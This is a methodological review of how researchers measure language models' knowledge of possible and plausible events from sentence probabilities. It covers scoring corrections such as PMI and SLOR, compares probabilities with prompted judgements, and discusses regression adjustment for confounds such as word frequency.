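The language models almost always preferred the possible event, but their preference for likely over unlikely events was weaker. Accuracy on the unlikely events rose with model size but stayed below the human level. The word-swap pairs contain more common words than the main set, yet the average on them was 89%, so rare words don't fully explain the gap.

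The best baseline reached 90% on impossible events, which makes the high score there less impressive. Most of these sentences are impossible because a verb such as "bought" needs a living subject. Kauf and colleagues suggest that models learn such requirements, called selectional restrictions, from text more easily than they learn how likely events are. The 78% on unlikely events is arguably better evidence of event knowledge, since three of the four baselines were at chance there.

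### Setting possibility against relatedness

Michaelov and colleagues gave the sentence about the cure different endings, from "doctor" to "stamp", to vary possibility, typicality and relatedness separately. They took the materials from experiments with human readers, and each comparison used 154 English or 57 Mandarin pairs.

The researchers ended each sentence with a full stop and included the full stop in the score. Without it, "discovered by the stamp" could be the start of "discovered by the stamp collector", which describes a possible event.

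They tested 35 base models according to the text, although their table of English scores lists 40. The table below gives the range across those 40 and the scores of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Range | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 96–100% | 100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86–98% | 98% |
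| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% | 97% |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% | 79% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% | 79% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% | 31% |

In the last row, which includes the parking-ticket example with the explorer and the brake, every model preferred the impossible sentence more than half the time. In Mandarin, where the sentences differed in the verb instead of the last noun, scores ranged from 22% to 50%. One pair contrasted a student who hung up a maths problem, which is odd but possible, with a student who baffled it, which is impossible. The effect therefore extends beyond English nouns after "by the".

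Michaelov and colleagues used the relatedness, rated plausibility and frequency of both endings to predict whether each model would get each English pair right. All of these had independent effects. Accuracy was higher when the possible word was more common and when the impossible word was less common. Frequency had the largest test statistics (χ² of 394 and 303, compared with 127 to 198 for the other measures), and the researchers call it a possible confound that needs further study. The 31% figure might therefore be different if the endings were matched for frequency.

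The low scores didn't improve with scale. In ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on most comparisons rose during training, and the larger models usually finished with the best scores. But in the comparison of "guest" with "medication", no model scored meaningfully above chance at any of 20 checkpoints.

The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an inanimate thing does something only a living being can do. The item sets are also small. With 154 pairs, a score of 31% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and with 57 pairs the margin is about 12 or 13. Testing many models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all processed the same sentences.

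### Missing knowledge or outweighed knowledge?

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness instead of knowledge of the world. But their figures indicate that the models do prefer possible events, and that relatedness outweighs this preference. Without the preference, models should score about 50% when the two endings are equally related to the context, but most scored between 70% and 80%.

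A rough calculation using log odds, here the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, shows how the two influences combine. P is the preference for possible events, and R is the preference for related words. With "patient" and "stamp", both preferences favour the right answer, so the log odds are P + R. With "guest" and "medication", they conflict, so the log odds are P − R.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the two values are 3.6 and −0.8, which gives P = 1.4 and R = 2.2. When both endings are related or both are unrelated, R should cancel, leaving only P, which predicts an accuracy of 80%. The model scored 79% in both comparisons.

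The same calculation for three fully trained Pythia models shows what the flat scores conceal:

| Parameters | "Guest" or "medication" | "Patient" or "stamp" | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 30% | 74% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 410 million | 28% | 96% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 billion | 29% | 95% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The smallest model has almost no preference for possible events. The two larger models clearly prefer them, but relatedness also affects these models more, and the two changes cancel out in the comparison where possibility and relatedness conflict. A researcher who ran only that comparison would conclude that the larger models had learned nothing about which events are possible.

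P may still not measure event knowledge. All the possible endings are animate and all the impossible ones are inanimate, so a model could prefer the possible endings by learning that "discovered by the" usually comes before a person. Differences in frequency or in the remaining plausibility could also contribute. A better test would use events that are impossible for reasons other than animacy, such as "The man was killed twice" and "She gave birth to her mother", which Kauf and colleagues suggest. *Shades of Zero* includes events that break physical laws and found that model probabilities broadly followed human ratings of likelihood, but its sentences didn't set relatedness against possibility.

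Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the knowledge is outweighed. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's internal states that separate one category of event from another. They found each direction by averaging the differences between the model's states for pairs of sentences, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and one about baking it inside a sigh (inconceivable). They then used these directions to classify sentences from other studies, including the English materials that Michaelov and colleagues used.

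In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified the sentences at least as well as sentence probability did. This was also true of the pairs in which relatedness favours the wrong answer. The models came from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and Michaelov and colleagues had tested several of them. The results for smaller models were much less clear.

These models evidently contain information about which events are possible, but their sentence probabilities don't reliably reflect it. A low score on sentence probability therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

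These results may not hold for current systems. The English comparison used only base models with up to 14 billion parameters, the newest from families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Any claim about a later, larger or instruction-trained model requires running the pairs on that model. The test is best run with all four combinations of related and unrelated endings, because the comparison with conflicting cues is hard to interpret without the others.

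### Conflicting cues with the same scored word

Two other designs create a conflict between association and meaning earlier in the text and score the same word in every condition, so the scored word's frequency does not vary.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Semantic Attraction?*, Cong, Chersoni and colleagues (2023) used 32 sets of sentences like "Julia saw the cake that the lady with the meal quite happily ate". Replacing "cake" with "beer" makes the sentence implausible, because people don't eat beer. Replacing "meal" with "wine" does not, because the lady isn't eating either. If "meal" makes "ate" more predictable than "wine" does, the effect must come from word association.

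GPT-2's surprisal at "ate" was 3.4 units higher with "beer" than with "cake", and 0.8 units higher with "wine" than with "meal". A food word therefore makes "ate" more predictable even when it isn't the verb's object, but much less than when it is. If "cake" and "meal" are about equally associated with "ate", association accounts for roughly a quarter of the plausibility effect. This estimate is rough because "meal" is also closer to the verb. The three models in the study are small and old, but the design would work just as well with newer ones.

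The effect of "meal" almost disappeared when the researchers averaged surprisal over the whole sentence, which is another reason to check the surprisal of each word.

In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) controlled for repetition, an especially strong form of association. They used short Dutch stories that end with Megan eating an apple "again". In one version, she had earlier eaten a yellow apple but not a green pear; in another, she had eaten a yellow pear but not a green apple. Both versions mention each fruit once before the final sentence, but "again" makes sense only in the first.

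All ten models, including Qwen3-8B and EuroLLM-9B, had higher surprisal at the final "apple" in the second version. The earlier mention of "apple" is closer to the end in that version, so a preference for recently mentioned words would have produced the opposite result. Repetition still had a separate effect. Surprisal was lower in the second version than in one where both fruits were pears, even though "again" is equally wrong in both.

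These stories still contain one local cue. The final sentence contains "een appel" ("an apple"), and the fruit that Megan ate also follows "een", while the one she didn't eat follows "geen" ("no"). A model could favour the noun that followed "een" earlier without working out what she had eaten. A second experiment avoids this by having two people each eat a different fruit, with no negation, and by varying the order in which the fruits appear. In a third experiment, which replaces "again" with "too", the Dutch-only models had similar surprisal in the two versions that mention each word once. Their success with "again" may therefore not extend to other words that refer back to earlier events.

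## Choosing and correcting the score

When a test can't score the same word in every condition, researchers often correct the score instead. They usually compare a sentence's probability with a baseline, which is how probable its words would be without the context under test. The choice of baseline determines which confounds the correction removes.

### Four scores for a whole sentence

In these formulas, log P(s) is the log-probability of sentence s, U(s) is the sum of its words' log-probabilities regardless of context, and ℓ is its number of tokens.

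| Score | Formula | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | log P(s) | nothing | length, frequency, collocation, relatedness, plausibility |
| Length-normalised probability | log P(s) / ℓ | much of the effect of length | frequency, collocation, relatedness, plausibility |
| Summed PMI | log P(s) − U(s) | word frequency | some effect of length, collocation, relatedness, plausibility |
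| SLOR | (log P(s) − U(s)) / ℓ | word frequency and much of the effect of length | collocation, relatedness, plausibility |

Pauls and Klein introduced SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, in 2012. Hu and colleagues show that it equals the average PMI between each token and the text before it.

In a reordering pair, both sentences normally have the same U(s) and the same ℓ, so all four scores prefer the same sentence and a correction achieves nothing. The choice matters for word-swap pairs. Here are four endings for "The cook peeled the…", with invented values in bits:

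| Ending | Makes sense | Tokens in sentence | Surprisal | Surprisal per token | Surprisal without context | Summed PMI | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| potato | yes | 5 | 32 | 6.4 | 55 | 23 | 4.6 |
| colander | no | 6 | 38 | 6.3 | 62 | 24 | 4.0 |
| kohlrabi | yes | 7 | 41 | 5.9 | 63 | 22 | 3.1 |
| table | no | 5 | 40 | 8.0 | 52 | 12 | 2.4 |

Raw probability correctly ranks "potato" above "colander" but wrongly ranks "table" above "kohlrabi", because "kohlrabi" is rare. PMI corrects the second ranking but gets the first wrong. The context makes "colander" 1,024 times more probable than usual and "potato" only 512 times, because colanders are rarely mentioned in general text but are common in kitchens. "Potato" is still 64 times more probable than "colander" in this sentence, but PMI compares only the increases. Dividing out frequency can therefore give a higher score to a rare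 word that is related to its context, even when the word makes no sense there.

Length normalisation has a different weakness, which is that it can favour rare words. Oba and Sugawara made the common choice of dividing by the number of tokens to reduce bias due to sentence length. But tokenisers tend to split rare words, and the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict from the first. These pieces increase the token count but add little surprisal, so they lower the average. In the example, this is enough to put "colander" slightly ahead of "potato".

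SLOR gets both choices right here, but only if U(s) uses the frequencies of whole words. Many researchers use token frequencies instead. Suppose the tokenizer splits "colander" into "col" and "ander", which have surprisals of 13 and 15 bits without context. They add up to 28 bits, compared with 22 for the whole word, because adding them ignores how often "ander" follows "col". The SLOR of the sentence with "colander" then rises from 4.0 to 5.0, which is again higher than the score with "potato".

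### How much to subtract

SLOR subtracts the whole frequency term and divides by the whole length. Tjuatja and colleagues replaced these fixed choices with two adjustable numbers, β and γ:

score = (log P(s) − β U(s) + γ) / ℓ

Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. The researchers instead estimated β and γ from human acceptability ratings of 1,450 sentences, separately for each model. The correlation between the resulting scores and the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than with SLOR and up to 0.33 higher than with raw probability.

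They found that β should be below 1. They also found that γ should be positive, which raises the scores of short sentences the most, so simply dividing by length had overcorrected. Adjusting β alone brought little or no improvement, so length seems to have been the bigger problem. Hu and colleagues' comparison of five scores on unpaired sentences also suggests this. The best two were length-normalised probability and SLOR, while subtracting frequency without dividing by length did worse.

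Both studies used sentences of very different lengths, and both tested grammar or acceptability. Tjuatja and colleagues also kept only pairs whose two sentences were equally plausible. Their values of β and γ therefore shouldn't be used in a test of plausibility, but the case for partial correction probably still applies. In the example above, without dividing by length, any β from about 0.1 to 0.85 would select both "potato" and "kohlrabi". A researcher should choose the weight before seeing the results, or estimate it on separate sentences, because trying several weights and keeping the one that gives the best result would exaggerate the model's ability.

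### Scoring one word or the whole sentence

Including more words in the score can weaken a real effect. Kauf and colleagues (2024) used 100 sets of short passages from an experiment with human participants. For example, the scored sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween", but not after "Anna was definitely a very cute child."

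Six models with 7 billion parameters gave the critical word, "beak", a higher probability after the sentence about the costume in 90% to 99% of cases. They gave the whole sentence a higher probability in only 76% to 84% of cases. The models adjusted to the unexpected "beak" and sometimes gave the words after it a higher probability than in the sensible passage.

For this kind of test, the critical word's score is the better main measure. The score for the rest of the sentence is also worth recording, because a later word can change whether the event makes sense, as "collector" does after "stamp".

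### Estimating word frequency from the model

PMI depends on the source of the word frequencies. In the sentence about seasoning soup, "salt" and "coriander" had almost the same PMI when the frequencies came from a published list, but their PMIs differed by about 6 bits when the frequencies were estimated from mGPT.

Hopton and colleagues prefer the model's own frequencies because a word's overall probability is an average of its probabilities across all contexts. A frequency list built from other text can distort PMI. For example, if coriander is ten times as common in the model's training text as in the text behind the list, using the list adds 3.3 bits to the word's PMI in every context.

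No one can average over every possible context, so Hopton and colleagues use a sample:

1. Let the model generate many texts without a prompt.
2. At each position in these texts, record the probability that the model gave to the target word, whether or not it went on to generate that word. For a word with several tokens, multiply the probabilities of its pieces.
3. Add up these probabilities to get an expected number of occurrences.
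4. Divide by the total number of words in the texts, and take the negative logarithm.

Suppose the texts contain 10,000 words. "Coriander" has a probability of 0.05 at one point in a recipe, and its probabilities everywhere else add up to 0.01. The expected count is 0.06, which gives a probability of 6 in a million and a surprisal of about 17.3 bits. Counting the word's occurrences would probably have given zero, and therefore no estimate.

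Even with 10 million generated texts, simple counting missed some of the words the researchers needed in each of 11 languages, and more than half of them in Finnish. In English, where the two methods could be compared, adding up probabilities reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 10 to 13. PMI values based on these estimates also predicted reading times better than values based on the frequency list. The method takes much more computation than looking words up in a list, although Hopton and colleagues found that using only each word's standard division into tokens saved time and gave similar results.

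The soup example is weaker evidence than it looks. The text that mGPT generated was mostly in languages such as Hebrew, Greek and Russian, so English words are rare in the sample. Without context, "salt", "soup", "was" and "with" each have 5 to 6.3 bits more surprisal in this sample than in the frequency list, about what one would expect if only 1% to 3% of the text were English. A shift that is the same for all words cancels out in a comparison between two of them. But "coriander" shifts by 11.4 bits, and the extra 6.4 bits account for nearly all of the difference in PMI between it and "salt".

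mGPT may really generate "coriander" unusually rarely, or the sample may have contained too few English texts about food. Hopton and colleagues recognise that texts in other languages may be uninformative and offer a version that samples each language separately. A model trained mainly on English would avoid the problem for an English test.

### A short context as the baseline

An easier way to get a baseline from the same model is to score the words again in a less informative context. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) developed this method for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. They had found that a model's probabilities for whole answers without context varied wildly, partly because models don't learn to produce isolated fragments.

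In one of their examples, the model has to choose whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3am". The baseline is the probability of each answer after the single word "because". With x for the full context, d for the short one and y for the answer, the score is:

domain-conditional PMI = log P(y | x) − log P(y | d)

This correction subtracts how probable the answer is as a reason for anything. It removes the effects of word frequency and the phrase's familiarity, and most of the effect of length. The corrected score still depends on how related the answer is to the bar and how plausible it is as a reason for closing.

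The method also helps when the correct answer is worded unusually. A model asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water may give most of its probability to "bathtub", leaving little for the listed answer, "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues also report that GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as North America's most populous nation, but switched to "Canada" when they wrote the correct answer as "U.S. of A."

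These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, on five of their tests:

| Test | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

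The model is out of date, but its results still show how much the choice of score matters. On OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, that choice changes accuracy by more than 20 points. No score is best on every benchmark, and on ARC-Easy both corrections lower accuracy.

The baseline's own accuracy is worth checking. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the smallest GPT-3 model in the study scored 58.5% with raw probability. Choosing the answer that was more probable without the passage or the question scored 62.2%. A result like this provides no evidence that the model used the passage.

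### Difference in differences

A baseline can keep more of the original sentence. In "The cook peeled the potato", a researcher could replace "peeled" with "mentioned", which leaves the cook in place but removes the reason to prefer a potato to a colander. The researcher then measures both final words in both contexts and subtracts one difference from the other. The values are again invented:

| Surprisal in bits | potato | colander | colander − potato |
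|---|---|---|---|
| The cook peeled the… | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| The cook mentioned the… | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Fall due to "peeled" | 5 | 2 | 3 |

"Potato" has a 6-bit advantage after "peeled" and a 3-bit advantage after "mentioned", so the difference in differences is 3 bits. Comparing the domain-conditional PMI of two answers is the same calculation, with the short context in place of "mentioned".

Each word's frequency appears in both rows and cancels, as does most of its relatedness to "cook", so this score favours "potato" while PMI favoured "colander". Plausibility and the familiarity of "peeled the potato" don't cancel, so the result could reflect knowledge that colanders have no peel, or just memory of a common phrase.

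The subtraction also assumes that any effect of frequency is the same number of bits in both contexts. As the test of negated adjectives showed, some contexts can offset more of a word's rarity than others. A word that is already nearly certain in the baseline also has little room to become more probable, however sensitive the model is to the meaning of peeling.

Working through the table by columns gives the same 3 bits and is more informative. "Peeled" lowers the surprisal of "potato" by 5 bits and that of "colander" by 2. Each figure compares a word with itself, so reporting both shows whether the effect comes from the right word.

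### When the baseline gap is large

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, give an example from grammar in which the two words start out very far apart. In "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon", the word "who" stands for the person being bothered, so "bother" needs no object after it. With "that" instead of "who", it does need one. The surprisals come from GPT-2, and the sentences from an earlier study by Lan and colleagues:

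| Surprisal in bits | you | soon | you − soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother… | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
| I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother… | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

After the first opening, "soon" is grammatical and "you" is not, yet GPT-2 assigns "you" a log probability almost 19 bits higher. Across the 8,064 items in the dataset, the average gap between the two kinds of word was about 11.5 bits, so we can learn little about grammar by comparing them directly.

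Pistotti and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because "soon" is much rarer than "you", but frequency alone can't explain it. A gap of 18.84 bits corresponds to 5.7 Zipf points, and even the most common English words have Zipf values below 8. For frequency alone to explain the gap, "soon" would have to occur less than about once in five million words. Most of the gap probably arises because "bother" is so often followed by the person bothered. This is another reason to prefer a baseline that keeps the verb over one that subtracts only word frequency.

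The difference in differences is −18.84 − (−17.57), or −1.27 bits, but the grammar predicts a positive value. The columns are more informative because they show that with "who", the surprisal of "soon" is slightly lower, as predicted, but the surprisal of "you" is also 1.63 bits lower, when it should be higher.

Even so, the correction is only partial, because the two openings differ in more than "who" and "that". Only the second mentions Jennifer, which could have caused part of the change. Pistotti and colleagues also object that a single number can't show which grammatical rules a model has learned.

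They therefore wrote new sentences in which only "who" or "that" changed, and compared the surprisal of identical words. On 33 sets of these sentences, "who" had a clear effect on the surprisal of identical words in all four sentence types, between 1.3 and 4.2 bits. GPT-2 made the right choice 51.5% of the time when different words were compared directly and 87.9% of the time by difference in differences. The same two methods had given 5.6% and 68.8% on the older sentences, so the results depended on the quality of the sentences as well as the choice of score.

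### Probabilities and prompted judgements

A researcher can avoid sentence probabilities by asking the model which sentence makes more sense. Hu and Levy (2023) found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that such answers generally revealed less linguistic knowledge than probabilities did. To answer, a model has to interpret the question as well as the sentences. They concluded that failing a prompt does not conclusively show that a model lacks the knowledge.

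In 2024, Kauf and colleagues compared the two readouts on plausibility, using the sentences about laptops, nannies and awards. They tested the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. These are Mistral's accuracies on pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reversal:

| Readout | Base | Trained to follow instructions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
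| Sentence probability | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes/no question with a definition of "plausible" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes/no question, both sentences judged correctly | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The best prompt was more accurate than sentence probability for the instruction-trained Mistral, but small changes to the question reduced its accuracy to chance. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any prompt. Sentence probability gave accuracies of 71% to 82% on these pairs across all six models, and at least 91% on the other two sets. Instruction training mostly left these accuracies unchanged or slightly lowered them. Kauf and colleagues concluded that probabilities were the more reliable measure.

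That conclusion needs updating for larger models. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 instruction-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on sentences that have the same words in the same order but differ in meaning because of emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

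Sentence probability did better than chance in every model and better than prompting in the smaller ones. But when Pasternak asked the models to choose between the two sentences, some of the larger ones scored much higher than they did with sentence probability. Gemma 4 31B reached the highest accuracy, 95.3%, with this kind of prompt. Asking about one sentence at a time generally worked less well.

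Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce emphasis unless the conversation already contains some. Both sentences are therefore improbable for a reason unrelated to meaning, which makes the comparison noisier. When the sentences are given in a prompt, it matters less whether the model would have written them. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy fell for both readouts, but more for sentence probability, even after allowing for its higher initial accuracy in many models.

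Tests of meaning often contain sentences that nobody would write, such as the ones about parking tickets from explorers and brakes, so a forced choice may work better than probability there too, though Pasternak tested only emphasis. A forced choice doesn't remove the confounds in the materials. Asking which event is more plausible still can't separate plausibility from who did what to whom. White and Arase also found that rare words lowered accuracy on yes/no questions.

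Prompts also bring a bias of their own, since a model may prefer the answer "A" regardless of the content. Pasternak therefore presented each pair twice, with the correct sentence first as A and then as B, and counted the pair as correct if:

log P("A" | correct is A) + log P("B" | correct is B) > log P("B" | correct is A) + log P("A" | correct is B)

This is another difference in differences, so a constant bias toward one letter cancels out. Suppose a model's scores favour "A" by 3 units and the correct sentence by 1. The correct answer's margin is then 4 when it is A and −2 when it is B. The average is 1, so the pair counts as correct, although the model scored "A" higher both times.

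The average can therefore be correct even when the model's preference is very weak. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same averaging but also measures how consistently a model picks the same sentence in both orders. It compares prompting with probability only for models whose consistency is above 0.6, and reports accuracy on the consistent items separately.

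Some commercial models don't provide probabilities, so they can only be tested by prompting. Oba and Sugawara asked GPT-5 to choose the more likely of two options, which they randomly labelled A and B. Random labelling prevents a preference for one label from favouring the correct answers overall, but it doesn't show which answers were decided by the label. They scored the open models by probability, so a difference between GPT-5 and those models could come partly from the scoring method. Prompting the open models with the same question would separate the effect of the method from differences between the models.

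Removing the premise, as in the test of negated adjectives, is a useful check with any readout. When Pasternak removed the context that determined which emphasis was correct, the larger models still did slightly better than guessing, so some answers could be guessed from the sentence alone. Their accuracy was much higher with the context, and only that improvement is evidence that they used the context.

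## Adjusting for confounds in the statistical analysis

A corrected score subtracts an amount the researcher fixes in advance. A regression instead estimates from the data how strongly the score depends on each confound, then compares the conditions after adjusting for those effects. It works with any readout and handles several confounds at once, but it usually removes less of a confound than researchers assume.

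### A regression with items and models

Suppose a researcher has measured the surprisal of possible endings such as "guest" and impossible ones such as "stamp" after "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". With many such items and several language models, a suitable regression is:

surprisal = β₀ + β₁ × condition + β₂ × frequency + β₃ × relatedness + β₄ × plausibility + item + model + error

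Condition is 0 for a possible ending and 1 for an impossible one. If frequency is in Zipf values, β₂ is the change in surprisal per Zipf point. The item term shifts surprisal by the same amount for all the endings of one sentence, and the model term does the same for all of one language model's surprisals. Statisticians call these two terms random effects, because the regression treats the items and models as samples from larger populations. The β terms are fixed effects, and a regression with both kinds is a mixed-effects regression.

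*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a test of basic world knowledge, uses a regression to predict whether a model gets an item right. The predictors are the kind of knowledge tested, the design of the item, word frequency and the number of words, and the regression includes random effects for items and models.

The coefficient β₁ is the expected difference in surprisal between an impossible and a possible ending with the same frequency, relatedness and rated plausibility. This is the right quantity for testing a claim about possibility. To test a claim about how likely events are, the researcher should leave plausibility out of the covariates (the variables a regression adjusts for).

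The effect of condition may also differ from item to item. A regression can allow for this with a random slope, which gives each item its own condition effect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding such slopes where condition varies within items, unless the regression then fails to converge. Without them, the model is fitted as if impossibility added the same number of bits in every sentence, and the confidence interval for β₁ is usually too narrow.

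### Many models, few sentences

Testing 50 items on eight models gives 400 differences between conditions, but they aren't independent observations. If "stamp" is an unusually odd ending, it is odd for all eight models.

Let σₐ be the standard deviation of the condition effect across items, and σₑ the remaining variation when different models process the same item. With I items and M models, the standard error of the average effect for those particular models is:

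standard error = √(σₐ² / I + σₑ² / (I × M))

More models shrink only the second term. With invented values of 4 bits for σₐ and 3 bits for σₑ, the results are:

| Items | Models | Standard error | Standard error if all observations were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Testing one model on 200 items is more useful than testing a hundred models on 50 items. To support a claim about language models in general, the analysis also needs a term for variation between models, and eight models from a few families give a poor estimate of that variation.

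Measurements from other tasks suggest the overlap between models is large. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified the same software packages, and their answers correlated at about 0.52. For M models with an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent models is M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), which here is about 1.6. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many models a researcher adds.

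*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between two models' errors on rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 with measures less affected by extreme items. Errors were not detectably less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a company or architecture, but also between more accurate models, regardless of who made them. Choosing models from different companies therefore reduces shared error less than one might hope.

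Psycholinguists have known a version of this problem since 1973, when Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies to claims about GPT-4. For example, two experimenters might each draw a sample of nouns and verbs and test whether people respond differently to the two kinds of word. If they treat their words as the only ones of interest, each may get a significant result that doesn't hold for the other's sample. Random effects for items widen the interval to account for this variation between words. They often leave the estimate almost unchanged, as *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) reports for a multilingual test of knowledge, so a stable coefficient doesn't show that the interval is right.

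### What the adjustment leaves behind

Random effects make the uncertainty estimates more realistic, but they don't correct a biased estimate. Lord (1958), in *Large-Sample Covariance Analysis When the Control Variable Is Fallible*, pointed out that the usual adjustment is too small when the control variable contains measurement error, as the values in every frequency list do.

The size of the shortfall follows from a short derivation. Let τ be the real effect of condition, and let b be the change in the score per unit of true frequency F:

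score = constant + τ × condition + b × F + noise

The conditions differ by d in average true frequency. The researcher has only a measured frequency X = F + e, where e is random error, unrelated to the condition, the true frequency or the noise in the score. The within-condition reliability r is the share of the variance in X, among words of the same condition, that comes from true frequency:

r = var(F) / (var(F) + var(e))

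1. The regression estimates the effect of frequency by comparing words within each condition. Error spreads the measured frequencies out without changing the scores, which flattens the slope from b to b × r.
2. The errors average out across words, so the conditions still differ by d in measured frequency. The regression therefore subtracts b × r × d.
3. The unadjusted difference between the conditions is τ + b × d. After the subtraction, the condition coefficient is τ + b × d × (1 − r).

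The last part, b × d × (1 − r), is spurious. Suppose that impossible endings are one Zipf point rarer than possible ones (d = −1), that surprisal falls by 3 bits per Zipf point (b = −3), that r is 0.7 and that the real effect of impossibility is 1 bit. The unadjusted difference is 4 bits. The regression removes 2.1 of the 3 bits due to frequency, which leaves an estimated condition effect of 1.9 bits, nearly twice the real one. If the model were not sensitive to possibility, the estimate would still be 0.9 bits.

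Trochim, in *Nonequivalent Groups Analysis*, demonstrates the problem with simulated data on 500 people, half of them in a programme that raises their scores by 10 points. The participants start 5 points ahead, and the analysis adjusts for a noisy test taken beforehand. The slope for that test should be 1 but comes out at 0.63, so the formula predicts a spurious effect of about 1.9 points. The estimated programme effect is 11.3 points, which is 1.3 too high, with a margin of error of 1.1.

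More data don't help, because the spurious part of the effect stays the same size while the confidence interval around it shrinks. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, calculated how often a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would find an effect that a confound fully explains. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate was 9% for 300 observations with correlations of 0.4, and 25% for 30,000 observations with correlations of 0.2. With a reliability of 0.4, the rate for 30,000 observations with correlations of 0.2 was 76%.

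The r in the formula is also lower than the reliability a researcher would quote for a frequency list. The BBC subtitle list and the British National Corpus correlate at 0.90. If that is the reliability across a vocabulary whose Zipf values have a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of about a third of a point. If the researcher picks words from a narrow band, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each condition, the error stays the same size but the real variation is much smaller. As a result, r falls to about 0.45 and the regression removes less than half of any frequency difference.

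Matching words on a noisy frequency list also leaves some of the frequency confound in place. Words for atypical objects are usually rarer than words for typical ones, so if the list shows an atypical word as equally common, it is more likely to have overestimated that word's frequency.

### Checking how much error would matter

A researcher rarely knows the reliability r but can try several values. In the example, the unadjusted difference was 4 bits, and the regression removed 2.1 and left 1.9. The corrected effect is 1.7 bits if r is 0.9, 1.0 if r is 0.7, and zero if r is 0.525, which is the share of the unadjusted difference that the regression removed. The same check works for any analysis with one noisy covariate. If adjusting removed 80% of the difference, a within-condition reliability of 0.8 is enough to make the rest spurious.

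Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities, using structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. Trochim suggests a simpler correction for each covariate value:

adjusted value = condition mean + r × (measured value − condition mean)

It gives an estimate of 9.3 for the simulated programme, with an interval that includes the true value of 10. In simulations of two other methods, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (2021) found that regression calibration gave accurate 95% intervals when reliability was at least 0.33, while simulation-extrapolation required a reliability of at least 0.625.

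These methods correct only for random error, not for systematic errors such as frequency counts that combine different meanings of a word. When several covariates are noisy, the error in each also affects the coefficients of the others, and the remaining bias can go in either direction. Error in plausibility ratings is often easier to reduce than to correct for. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six has 0.8 and the average of 18 has 0.92.

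### Covariates that can't be separated from condition

For pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and its reversal, plausibility ratings correlate strongly with condition. If a researcher adds the rating to a regression that already contains condition, it becomes hard to separate their effects. When the correlation between the two is 0.95, the standard error of the condition effect is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and at 0.99 it is about 7 times that baseline.

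The coefficient also becomes hard to interpret, because it compares possible and impossible sentences of equal plausibility, and the data may contain no such sentences. The regression then extrapolates from the slope within each group, so the estimate depends on the relationship being linear. Plotting plausibility separately for each condition shows how much the two distributions overlap. If they barely overlap, the researcher has to write new items, such as odd but possible events that people rate almost as low as impossible ones.

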